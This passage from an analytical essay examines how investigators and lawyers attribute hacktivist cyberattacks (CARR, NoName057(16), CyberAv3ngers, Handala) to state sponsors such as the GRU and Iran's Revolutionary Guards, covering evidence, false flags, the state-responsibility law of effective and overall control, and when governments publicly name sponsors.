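Mandiant relied on less direct evidence when it studied three pro-Russian Telegram channels in 2022. XakNet Team, Infoccentr and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn presented themselves as patriotic volunteers and published data stolen from Ukrainian organisations. Mandiant compared the dates of 16 leaks with those of GRU attacks using CaddyWiper, malware that erases disks, and found that four leaks came within 24 hours of an attack (The Hacker News, 2022). Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant Unveils Russian GRU's Cyber Playbook Against Ukraine* reports that some channels leaked data from the same organisations that the malware had hit.

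Twelve of the leaks did not fit this pattern, so the timing alone is suggestive at best. Still, a volunteer with no connection to the GRU would have had to steal an organisation's files just before somebody else erased them, more than once. XakNet also leaked a technical artefact that Mandiant considered unique to one of the GRU's intrusions, which is stronger evidence because it connects the channel to a particular operation.

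Mandiant concluded with moderate confidence that the channels' moderators were coordinating with the GRU. It didn't know whether the moderators were GRU officers or outsiders who received material from them. Google's researchers thought XakNet's members had to be one or the other.

Mandiant later found that it had named the wrong part of the GRU. In 2022 it had attributed the activity to APT28, which Roncone and colleagues link to the GRU's Unit 26165. APT28 and another group, APT44, had both been inside the same victim's network, and Mandiant had mixed up their traces. After separating them, it attributed the intrusions connected with Cyber Army of Russia Reborn to APT44 with high confidence. APT44, better known as Sandworm, is Unit 74455, which managed the server in the Guccifer 2.0 case. The mistake did not affect the attribution to Russia, but it would matter to a prosecutor who wanted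 to charge particular officers.

### Payments and orders: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn

Roncone and colleagues describe several pieces of evidence linking Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) to APT44. Google's analysts saw someone create CARR's YouTube channel from infrastructure they attributed to APT44. APT44 also used its infrastructure to take data from victims' networks, and the data then appeared on CARR's Telegram channel. Once, after a series of errors by APT44's operators, CARR claimed credit for an attack that had not yet happened.

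That is very hard for an independent group to do, but it proves only that somebody told CARR about the plan. Mandiant judged that APT44 could "direct and influence" CARR, and Google's analysts went further, saying that APT44 had created and controlled it. Even so, APT44 may not have been behind everything CARR did. In early 2024 CARR posted videos of someone haphazardly changing the controls at water facilities in Poland and the United States. American officials confirmed incidents at some of the places CARR named, but Mandiant could not connect them to APT44.

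*United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova*, a July 2025 indictment that the Justice Department announced that December, adds details of payments and instructions that security companies could not see. It focuses on "Cyber_1ce_Killer", a name that prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer. This person allegedly created CARR's Instagram, Twitter and YouTube accounts, told its leaders what kinds of victims to choose and paid for denial-of-service attacks. In February 2024 he ordered members not to touch the rented service "until I give the command".

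In March 2024 he told a leader of the group that his organisation would stop paying for these attacks, which did no damage. He wanted CARR to help destroy the enemy's information systems. If Russia hit Kyiv with missiles, he added, it wouldn't need to flood websites. But the attacks went on: in April a member arranged payment to an illegal denial-of-service provider, and in October others looked for ways to raise the money themselves. So even on the prosecutors' account, the sponsor could withdraw its support without changing what the group did.

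The indictment has some weak points. A name "associated with" an officer does not prove that the officer sent every message, and although CARR's members believed that Cyber_1ce_Killer was a Russian agent, people online can pretend to be agents. The allegation about the YouTube channel matches what Google saw, but prosecutors may have got it from Google, in which case it is not independent confirmation. Other details suggest that a second agency was involved. One member allegedly described another as an "FSB Captain", and the group's leaders told members to collect stolen data that could go to the FSB.

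### Employees behind the volunteers: NoName057(16)

The US Justice Department linked NoName057(16) to the Russian state through its members' employer. When it announced the charges, the department said that several members worked for the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment, an organisation that Russia's president ordered created in 2018. The organisation's official purposes included keeping the internet safe for young people. Its employees allegedly built the network behind DDoSia, the attack software that NoName057(16)'s volunteers ran.

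Outsiders have trouble discovering whether a hacktivist group works for a state. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* found "scant evidence" of contact between NoName057(16) and Russian intelligence, and inferred a probable link from the group's ties to other hackers. For example, NoName057(16) had formed an alliance with Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), and one of its leaders had been a CARR administrator. Such ties show that people know each other, but not whether any of them works for a state. Payroll records or internal messages could settle the question, but companies that track hackers from outside seldom see them.

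Victoria Dubranova, the only defendant whom the Justice Department named in the announcement, pleaded not guilty in both the CARR and the NoName057(16) cases.

### CyberAv3ngers

In late 2023 hackers broke into water utilities' small industrial computers, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, in the United States and elsewhere. They presented themselves as activists protesting against Israel's actions in Gaza, and left a message on the screens saying that all equipment "made in Israel" was a legal target for "CyberAv3ngers". *Beyond Hacktivism*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they compromised at least 75 devices.

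The Treasury Department instead blamed hackers affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*, which announced sanctions on six officials of the Guards' Cyber-Electronic Command. The law firm Willkie dates the sanctions to 2 February 2024 in *US designates six IRGC-CEC officials linked to cyberattacks against critical infrastructure* (2024).

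The United States sanctioned the six more than two months after the attack. The notice lists them "for being leaders or officials" of the command, without alleging that any of them ordered the intrusions. CSIS overstated this claim when it wrote that they were sanctioned "for directing the operation", and it wrongly dated the sanctions to within a month of the attack. The notice doesn't mention the name CyberAv3ngers or describe any forensic evidence, so readers have to trust that the United States has good reasons for its attribution.

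Some public evidence supports the same conclusion. CSIS reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several security companies thought the group had more money and better tools than hacktivists normally do. This argument is not very persuasive for the 2023 attacks, because CISA's advisory at the time blamed poor password security and devices open to the internet. It is stronger for the group's later work. Stratfor describes a December 2024 report in which the security company Claroty attributed new malware aimed at industrial equipment to CyberAv3ngers.

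### Handala and the pro-Iran groups of 2026

Dozens of groups now attack Iran's enemies under their own names, and there is much less published evidence about most of them. CSIS describes an analysis of more than 250,000 Telegram messages from over 178 hacktivist and proxy groups during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The groups mobilised as soon as the air strikes began, chose similar targets and exchanged attack scripts. CSIS takes this as a sign of "orchestration rather than organic hacktivist activity".

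DomainTools looked at many of the same groups in July 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. It describes a loose network, with no single command, that shares target lists and rented tools and often claims attacks within hours of military events. It still calls many of the groups proxies with "varying degrees of likely support" from Iran. Some joined from elsewhere, including the pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Killnet, which DomainTools regards as opportunists.

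Handala is one of the most capable groups in the survey. It steals and publishes data, exposes people's identities and has recently used malware that erases files. DomainTools finds that Handala's operations closely match Iran's aims, but describes any formal command relationship as "unconfirmed". CSIS also listed it among the groups that nobody had officially tied to the Iranian government at the time. Iran's past use of fronts justifies suspicion, and CSIS recommends scepticism towards every such group that claims independence. But past cases are not enough to tell whether a new group is a front or a group of sympathisers.

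### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The cases differ in which links to a state investigators have published.

| Name | People | Machines or tools | Money | Orders | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guccifer 2.0 | GRU officers (alleged) | Shared servers and VPN account (alleged) | Shared bitcoin (alleged) | The officers acted themselves | Phrases searched before the post (alleged) |
| XakNet | GRU officers or their direct partners (Google's assessment) | Artefact from a GRU intrusion | Not shown | Not shown | Some leaks on the three channels within a day of an attack |
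| CARR | A persona associated with a GRU officer (alleged) | APT44 infrastructure | Rented attack services (alleged) | Kinds of target, and when to attack (alleged) | A claim before the attack |
| NoName057(16) | Employees of a state-founded body (alleged) | Attack network built by those employees (alleged) | State funding (alleged) | Targets chosen by the group's leaders (alleged) | Attacks that follow political news |
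| CyberAv3ngers | Hackers affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards (stated by the US) | Later malware for industrial equipment | Unusual funding (CISA, as CSIS reports it) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Handala, in DomainTools' survey | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Unconfirmed | Operations that fit Iran's aims |

Timing can be very weak or very strong evidence, depending on whether the event was public. Suppose investigators think a group is as likely to have a sponsor as not. Suppose also that 90 per cent of sponsored groups launch attacks soon after an air strike, but that 80 per cent of independent groups do too, because everyone follows the same news. If the group attacks after a strike, the probability that it has a sponsor is:

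0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The investigators have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the group claims credit for a state's secret attack before it happens. Perhaps one sponsored group in ten ever makes that mistake, while one independent group in a thousand does so by luck. The probability becomes:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

The figures are invented, but they show why one premature post from CARR may reveal more than thousands of Telegram messages sent during a war. By the same reasoning, to support its argument about the June 2025 war, CSIS would need to find behaviour that independent groups rarely show, such as attacks on targets that only the Iranian military had reason to know about.

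### Planted clues and hijacked machines

Attackers can plant convincing technical evidence to mislead investigators. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer struck computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky discovered that a hidden record of the software used to build it exactly matched the record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. When they compared the record with the rest of the file, they found that the code relied on software newer than the tools listed, so somebody must have copied the record from Lazarus.

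Roncone and colleagues attribute the attack to APT44, and think Russia was probably retaliating for its suspension over doping. The Justice Department (2020) indicted officers of Unit 74455 over a series of attacks that included this one. The forgery failed because its makers got a detail wrong. A more careful one might have taken longer to detect, and nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed.

A name can also be a false flag, the term investigators use for a deception about who is behind an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mandiant believes that the GRU used several personas between 2014 and 2018 to misdirect attribution, including one whose name, CyberCaliphate, suggested jihadists.

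Turla, the Russian-speaking group that researchers have tried to connect with Moonlight Maze, posed a different problem because the misleading clues in its attacks were genuine. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency announced that Turla had obtained Iranian hackers' tools and broken into the servers that controlled them. It then used those servers to put its own malware on the computers of victims that interested it. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly didn't know. An investigator who found the Iranian tools on a victim's computer could have traced them correctly to Iran and still blamed the wrong country for the theft. Studying the code more closely would not have revealed the mistake, because the code really was Iranian, so the agencies had to see both groups at work.

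Criminals' machines can mislead investigators in the same way. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* describes how APT28 took over Moobot, a network of hijacked devices that criminals had built, and used it for its own spying.

### When the operator is right and the sponsor is wrong

Investigators can also identify the attackers correctly but name the wrong sponsor. Rid and Buchanan imagine this happening after the Shamoon attack, which a group calling itself the "Cutting Sword of Justice" claimed in reality. In their example, Saudi investigators correctly trace the attack to a few local Shia activists. Prejudice against Shia activists then leads the investigators to assume that Iran sent them, even without a forged clue.

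Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that hackers had attacked water utilities in at least twelve US states. Some American officials suspected groups linked to Iran, which had attacked such systems before and was now at war with the United States. CISA had not publicly attributed the intrusions by late August 2026, possibly because it was keeping its findings secret or was unsure who was responsible. Iran's past attacks and the war would have made these groups natural suspects even if someone else had carried out the intrusions.

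Hackers with a known sponsor may also be working for themselves. The same article describes a group that the Treasury accuses of regularly carrying out operations for Iran's intelligence ministry since at least 2023. Its members also worked for profit, and in 2025 two of them allegedly stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company, which was unlikely to serve the ministry's interests. A week before the Treasury listed five people, prosecutors had charged four of them in a case about a hacking-for-hire firm that served the Revolutionary Guards. Identifying one of these people as the operator would therefore leave at least three possible beneficiaries: the ministry, the Guards and the hacker himself.

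A group's own claims are no more reliable. After an attack disrupted the Ukrainian phone company Kyivstar in December 2023, both Solntsepek and Killnet said they were involved. Ukraine's security service blamed Russian military intelligence, which Mandiant has linked to Solntsepek. Killnet's founder already had a reputation for inventing successes, and he had sold the group to a new administrator by then. Such changes can also mislead investigators, because evidence about a group from one year may describe people who have left by the next.

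### Groups of real volunteers

Some hacktivists are who they say they are. Tech Monitor reported that in 2022 Ukraine's digital minister publicly invited anyone with "digital talents" to join an "IT army". Many who answered were civilians. Unlike states that hide behind hacktivist fronts, Ukraine's government had openly asked them to join, so no one had to uncover its role.

Anonymous Sudan shows how easily suspicion of a Russian front can go too far. The group flooded Western websites with traffic and said it was repaying Russia for earlier help. Several security researchers concluded that it was a Russian front with a Sudanese name. In October 2024, American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. The charges do not rule out Russian help, but the group's claim to be Sudanese, which had seemed the least believable part of its story, was apparently true.

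Small groups may want people to think they have a state sponsor. DomainTools describes one, APT Iran, whose name imitates the labels that security companies give to state hackers. The company sees no sign of unusual skill and thinks the name mainly serves to make the group look more important. An analyst who assumes that every front has a hidden sponsor could easily be misled by such a group.

Other volunteers do a state's work without any contact with it. Two groups with no known connection to Russia, Alixsec and Alligator Black Hat, joined a pro-Russian alliance, probably to gain attention, and attacked targets that CARR and NoName057(16) had chosen. If the American allegations are correct, people working for the Russian state made some of those choices, so the volunteers may have attacked targets that a government helped to select.

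## How much control makes a state responsible for a proxy?

Even solid proof that a state sponsored an attack may not make the state responsible under international law. Lawyers also have to show that the proxy's conduct counts as the state's own and broke a rule that binds the state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) calls the first of these findings "legal attribution". A foreign minister can accuse a sponsor based on an intelligence assessment, but the accusation alone gives no right to take countermeasures. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as freezing another state's assets, that a victim may use to make a lawbreaking state stop.

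In the Putter Panda case, it would be easy to attribute the hacking to China legally, but hard to show that it broke international law. If CrowdStrike was right, the hackers belonged to a Chinese army unit, so their actions count as China's. But they were spying, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, cited by the think tank interface, says that customary law does not prohibit espionage in itself. The manual is a non-binding 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, and customary law is the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The spying would be unlawful only if some part of it broke another rule.

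### Officers, contractors and hired hackers

The main rules on attribution come from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Chen and colleagues find wide agreement that the articles on attribution reflect customary law, although the set is not a treaty.

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. It is responsible even if an officer disobeyed orders, as long as he acted in an official capacity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. The state would not be responsible for an officer who was stealing purely for himself. An outside group can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the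 state and has no real autonomy. A persona run by GRU officers is legally the GRU, so fronts are the simplest case in law, however hard they are to unmask.

Article 5 covers private bodies that exercise governmental authority under a state's law, such as a company with a contract to run national cyber defence. It rarely applies to proxies, because a state is unlikely to authorise a covert attack in its legislation.

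Most arguments about proxies concern Article 8, which attributes conduct to a state if the people involved were following its instructions or were under its "direction or control". In *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016), Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are separate tests and that any one is enough. The drafting history supports him. A 1974 draft covered only people acting "on behalf of" a state, and a later one required "direction and control". The commission then replaced "and" with "or" because it did not want to demand both.

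A state gives instructions when it asks a group to carry out a particular operation. The state does not have to specify every detail, and if its order is vague, it may be responsible for whatever the group reasonably takes the order to mean. A general appeal to patriotic hackers is not an instruction. During the Iranian revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini called on young people to step up their attacks on the United States, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this did not authorise anyone to seize the American embassy.

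A state is usually not responsible for what a proxy does well beyond its instructions, but it is responsible for what its own officers do, even if they disobey orders. This gives states a legal reason to prefer proxies even when they expect investigators to find out about them.

Direction is the least studied of the three. Mačák takes it to mean a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate group without ordering each act. Threats or payments can be evidence of such a relationship. He suggests direction may fit Stuxnet, since outside programmers reportedly wrote parts of the malware, probably without knowing its full purpose.

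Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for a private group's conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran did this in the embassy case, when its leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. Praise alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic hackers had interfered in the American election. Hakmeh and colleagues think Article 11 would have applied only if he had unequivocally endorsed the hackers' acts as part of a Russian state effort. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests that a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect the operation from attempts to stop it.

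### Effective control and overall control

The ICJ set out the strictest reading of "control" in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. The United States would have been responsible only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

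According to Mačák, a state has effective control if it helps plan an operation, chooses the targets and provides support throughout. It must be able to control how the operation begins, proceeds and ends, but need not control every unlawful act along the way. The ICJ confirmed the test in the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* case, which concerned Serbia's responsibility for the crimes of Bosnian Serb forces. It found the state's control insufficient in that case, as it had in *Nicaragua*.

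The looser test comes from a criminal trial. In 1999 the appeal judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the war in which Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, had committed crimes was international. That depended on whether a foreign state controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges required only "overall control", which a state has if it supports a group with money, training, equipment or operational help and also helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations. The state need not control the particular operation that broke the law.

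Mačák thinks a state that gives hackers its own malware and coordinates the choice of targets with them would probably have overall control but not effective control. However, the tribunal limited the overall control test to organised armed groups with something like a military structure, and kept the effective control test for individuals and loose groups. Few hacktivists have a chain of command, so adopting overall control would change less than its supporters hope.

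The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007. Mačák agrees, because the tribunal that devised the test needed only to classify a war, not to decide whether a state was responsible. Chen and colleagues report that a minority of scholars and institutions still prefer overall control for organised groups. They think it could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states adopted it, but that this has not happened yet. The looser test has more support in wartime. Hakmeh and colleagues write that overall control is generally enough to make a state responsible for a group's violations of the law of armed conflict.

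The *Tallinn Manual* applies the effective control test to cyber operations. In one of its examples, a state secretly hires a software company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversees production and makes sure the program reaches the intended victims. The state would be responsible because it controls the operation throughout. Chen and colleagues write that a state is not responsible under Article 8 merely for offering sympathy, encouragement, money, tools, a safe place to live or a promise to ignore the activity.

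Most of what investigators publish about hacktivist groups concerns these kinds of help. Even the detailed American allegations about Cyber Army of Russia Reborn are ambiguous. The GRU's alleged orders about when to attack look like instructions or control, but the attacks continued after the GRU threatened to stop paying, so it may not have been able to end them. A court would have to examine each attack separately.

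### Degrees of responsibility

Policymakers often need finer distinctions than responsible or not responsible. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposes a ten-step "spectrum of state responsibility". He thinks analysts suffer from "attribution fixation", the belief that they must identify the attacking machines before they can say which country was behind an attack. He would instead start by holding nations responsible for major attacks launched from their territory or by their citizens, and then ask what each government did. The last column below shows how the articles apply to his categories.

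| Healey's category | What the government does | Does the attack count as the state's own? |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | No |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | No |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy | No |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support | Not on the basis of support alone |
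| State-coordinated | Suggests targets or other details | Only if the coordination amounts to direction or control |
| State-ordered | Tells a proxy to carry out the attack | Yes, under Article 8 |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own cyber forces, which attack without permission | Yes, if they acted in an official capacity |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Yes, under Article 4 |
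| State-integrated | Combines its own forces with proxies | Yes for its forces, and for proxies that it directs or controls |

A government can give attackers a great deal of help before the law treats their conduct as the government's own. Healey's spectrum categorizes that help, which also helps show when an accusation is vague. *What Does "Responsibility" Mean for Attribution?* (2014) compares the FBI's statement that North Korea was "responsible" for the Sony Pictures attack with the spectrum, and finds that the statement could cover a range of categories.

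Starting from territory and citizenship can lead investigators to the wrong state. In Lin's story, George is a Chinese citizen working in Greece, so investigators using Healey's method would look first at China and Greece, although the attack may have served Russia. They would probably clear both governments once they used the spectrum to assess what each had done, but a public accusation might come before that.

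Maurer's three types, delegation, orchestration and sanctioning, describe a state's relationship with a group, while Healey's categories describe the state's part in an attack. That part may vary between attacks even if the relationship stays the same. For example, a state that orchestrates a group with money and logistics may order one attack and have no knowledge of the next until it is reported. Article 8 requires lawyers to look at the particular attack, so they can use Maurer's types to work out what evidence to expect but not to decide the case.

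### One group, three kinds of help

Suppose the ministry pays Northern Tide, the invented group that flooded a foreign port's website, a monthly sum and lets it choose its own targets. The payments alone are neither an instruction nor effective control. They meet only half of the overall control test, because the ministry takes no part in planning. Healey would call the attack state-shaped, and Maurer would probably call the relationship orchestration. If the ministry used the money to steer the group over time, a lawyer could argue that it was directing the group, but would need evidence of the steering as well as the payments.

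If a ministry official tells the group to attack the port and the group obeys, the state is responsible for the attack under Article 8, regardless of which control test is used. Healey would call the attack state-ordered, and if the ministry regularly commands the group, Maurer would call the relationship delegation. If the official only mentions that the port would make a good target, and the group decides for itself to attack, the state is probably not responsible. Hakmeh and colleagues say that suggesting targets is not enough in itself. Responsibility could therefore depend on the exact wording of the official's message, which investigators may not have.

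An order to attack the port would also not cover everything the group did next. If Northern Tide then attacked a hospital because it was enjoying the publicity, the ministry would not be responsible for that attack under the test of instructions. It might still be responsible if it had been directing or controlling the group's wider campaign.

Finally, suppose the ministry has never contacted the group but knows who its members are, and the police decline to arrest them. Healey would call the attack state-ignored, and Maurer would call the relationship sanctioning. The attack can't be attributed to the state under any of the tests. The remaining legal question is whether the state had a duty to stop it.

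### The duty to stop attacks from one's territory

States may have a duty of due diligence, meaning they must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the attack, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the state controlled the attackers. The idea goes back to the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

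The duty requires reasonable effort, not success, and how much a state must do depends on its means. Hakmeh and colleagues suggest that a state might have to make hacking a crime, monitor harmful activity and set up a response team that foreign governments can contact.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful cyber acts. This norm is voluntary, and states disagree about whether international law also imposes a binding duty, known as due diligence. Most states that have published a position say it does, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that due diligence is part of customary law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty applies only when a state knows of an attack or also when it should have known, and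 whether it requires states to prevent attacks or only to stop those under way.

France and Switzerland say that a breach of the duty of due diligence can justify countermeasures. If Northern Tide attacked a French port and the ministry ignored requests to stop it, France could rely on that duty without showing who had chosen the target. The United States could not do so without contradicting its own position. Even if every state accepted the duty, someone would have to enforce it. Hakmeh and colleagues see no sign that Russia investigates the large amount of cybercrime that comes from its territory, and they expect the duty to have little effect on Russia's use of proxies.

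The Geneva Conventions forbid states at war from encouraging private groups to violate the law of armed conflict, for example by attacking hospitals. In peacetime, according to Mačák, no general rule prohibits a state from inciting others to do wrong, so a government can urge hackers to attack another country without becoming responsible for the result. He thinks the law should fill this gap.

### Do high thresholds reward states that use proxies?

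Critics of effective control say it lets states benefit from an attack without being held responsible. Hakmeh and colleagues point out that the rules date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly had to come from a state. Hackers can buy or rent what they need. A sponsor can therefore get results with a little money and a few hints, deliberately staying below the threshold. Hakmeh and colleagues quote two scholars who call the result a "normative safe zone" for proxies.

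Mačák replies that easier attribution would also make it easier for states to make unfounded accusations, which could escalate a conflict. Canfil (2016) gives this concern some support in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, where he concludes that states are likely to have backed proxy attacks under much narrower conditions than people usually assume. If so, a rule that inferred state responsibility from shared aims or nationality would often be wrong.

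But this reply confuses how much control a state must have with how strong the evidence must be. Lawmakers could make states responsible for groups they fund and still demand convincing proof of the funding. That would not lead to more accusations against states that had paid nobody. It would make states that fund groups responsible for attacks they had not ordered and might not have wanted. That is a different objection, and it is weaker when the state knew what kind of attacks its money was for.

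The standard of proof is unsettled. Chen and colleagues describe a prevailing view that a victim needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country may itself break the law. Some scholars would instead make a state prove its innocence if an attack came from its infrastructure. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law. Such a rule could also put the burden of proof on the wrong state. When Turla used Iranian hackers' servers, for example, Iran would have had to prove that it was not responsible.

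The threshold may also have little effect on whether governments invoke international law. Hakmeh and colleagues find that no state has explicitly linked a public attribution to a violation of international law, even though some attributions name units such as the GRU, whose conduct is plainly the state's. Governments may lack evidence, fear retaliation or want to keep the rules vague to protect their own operations. A lower threshold would not remove any of these reasons. Changing the rules would also take years and need the consent of states that benefit from them, so Hakmeh and colleagues would rather hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers.

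### Prosecuting the hackers

A prosecutor can charge a hacker without any finding that a state was responsible. For an ordinary computer crime, the prosecutor only has to prove what the defendant did and that the court has jurisdiction. If Northern Tide's members broke the law of the port's country, prosecutors there would not need to show that the ministry paid them, although evidence of payment might help explain the crime.

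The same is true of international crimes. In December 2025 the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court published a policy on crimes that people commit or assist by cyber means. Hakmeh and colleagues explain that someone who knowingly helps with such a crime, for example by carrying out online surveillance to guide missile strikes on civilians, can also be liable. Even the head of a company that rents servers to the attackers could be liable in some circumstances. Ukraine's security service has said it is sending the court evidence about the attack on Kyivstar. But the court deals only with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so most attacks on websites fall outside its jurisdiction.

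In a war, close ties to a state can protect a hacker from prosecution. Members of the armed forces, and of organised groups under a responsible command, may qualify as combatants. The enemy may attack combatants, but they have certain legal protections if captured. Most hacktivists are civilians, and a country that captures them can try them under its own law.

Prosecutions are of limited use because the suspects often live in the country that benefits from their work and may never face trial unless they travel. Police can still seize their equipment elsewhere, as they did in an operation against NoName057(16) that took down more than 100 servers, but Hakmeh and colleagues found that proxies often rebuild quickly.

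## When do governments name a sponsor, and what does naming achieve?

A government that has identified an attack's sponsor must still decide whether to name it publicly. It can accuse the sponsor in public, complain in private, or share its findings only with its own agencies and partners. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, offer a framework for this choice. They argue that naming sponsors more often is not always better, and that a government should decide what it wants an accusation to achieve before an attack forces it to respond.

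### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Some of the aims in the framework concern the attacker. An accusation may deter further attacks by shaming a government or preparing the way for sanctions. It may also slow the attackers down, because they have to replace their tools and work out how investigators caught them. Governments can also use an accusation to show other states what behaviour they consider unacceptable, and a joint accusation can build a coalition. Publishing technical details helps organisations protect their networks. At home, outsiders can't see how good an intelligence agency is at attribution, so a well-publicised success may help it defend its budget.

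An accusation can have the wrong effect on some of these audiences. Egloff and Smeets imagine the jihadist group ISIS briefly flooding British government websites with traffic. Naming ISIS would not shame it, and might convince the public that the group could do much worse. Other governments may also learn from the publicity. Some people think Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because Russia's had attracted so much attention in the United States.

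Governments usually stay silent because the evidence comes from a secret source. If an agency has been reading the attackers' messages, publishing them may end its access, although it can also learn from watching the attackers rush to clean up. Allies spy on each other and rarely want a public quarrel about it. An official accusation may also make a later trial less fair. But a government that ignores an activity for years may seem to accept it. A security company or newspaper may also publish first, so that the government no longer decides whether the accusation becomes public.

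One of the most detailed public accusations came from the Netherlands. In April 2018 four GRU officers flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Dutch counter-intelligence officers, who had received a tip from Britain, caught them in a car with hacking equipment near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Dutch expelled the men but said nothing publicly until 4 October, when they held a press conference and showed the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

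This evidence was unusually easy to publish because the Dutch had caught the men in person. Egloff and Smeets point out that if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU's computers, they would have found it much harder to show how they knew. The delay also gave them time to recruit allies. Within a day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had supported the Dutch, British and American accusations.

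Britain and the Netherlands said that Russia had shown disregard for global rules. Egloff and Smeets doubt that this was a good case for setting norms, because the US National Security Agency had itself broken into United Nations networks. They think the accusation made more sense as a way of pushing back against the GRU. At the time, the OPCW was testing samples from the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Egloff and Smeets infer the Dutch government's aims from news reports and official statements.

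### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation helps to show how much certainty an accusation needs. Suppose a correct accusation is worth B to a government, a wrong one costs C, and silence costs nothing. If the government puts the probability that it has the right sponsor at p, the expected value of accusing is:

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong accusation does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, B is 1 and C is 3, and the government should accuse only if p is above 0.75. The threshold is much lower for a reversible step that does little harm if mistaken. Suppose the country whose port Northern Tide attacked privately asks the suspected ministry for an explanation. If a mistaken question does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, C is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. The probability of state responsibility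 in the invented investigation was about 0.57, so the government should ask but not yet accuse.

That assumes asking the question is as useful as making the accusation. If the ministry is likely to ignore the question, B might be only 0.1, which raises the threshold to about 0.71. The fact that a mistake would do little harm doesn't by itself justify acting on weak evidence.

The formula also leaves out the harm from revealing secrets, which a government suffers even if its accusation is right. If that harm is S, the threshold becomes (C + S) ÷ (B + C). With B at 1, C at 3 and S at 0.5, the government needs a probability of 0.875, and if S is larger than B, it should never accuse. Public anger at silence lowers the threshold. If the harm from staying silent is 1 and there are no secrets to protect, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

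Other omissions are harder to quantify. A government may do better to wait for more evidence, unless it is in a crisis. An attribution may also be only partly right, as when Mandiant correctly blamed the GRU but named the wrong unit. Nobody can measure B, C or p, so officials who have already decided to accuse someone can adjust their estimates until the result supports the accusation. The formula also assumes that attackers will behave the same way whatever the victim does, an assumption that two formal models drop.

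### When tolerating an attack is rational

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" in which one player decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to blame it for the attack. Blame hurts the attacker and benefits the victim if the attacker is vulnerable to it; otherwise it does the attacker no harm and leaves the victim worse off, for example because the victim has made a threat it can't carry out.

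A "knowledgeable" victim can tell which kind of attacker it faces. One that is not knowledgeable has to rely on its estimate, v, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. It should blame the attacker if:

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the loss from staying silent. (The paper's conclusion prints the formula differently, apparently by mistake.) If n is zero, this has the same form as C ÷ (B + C). But v is the probability that blame will hurt the attacker, not that the accused is guilty, so a government can be certain who attacked it and still have good reason to say nothing.

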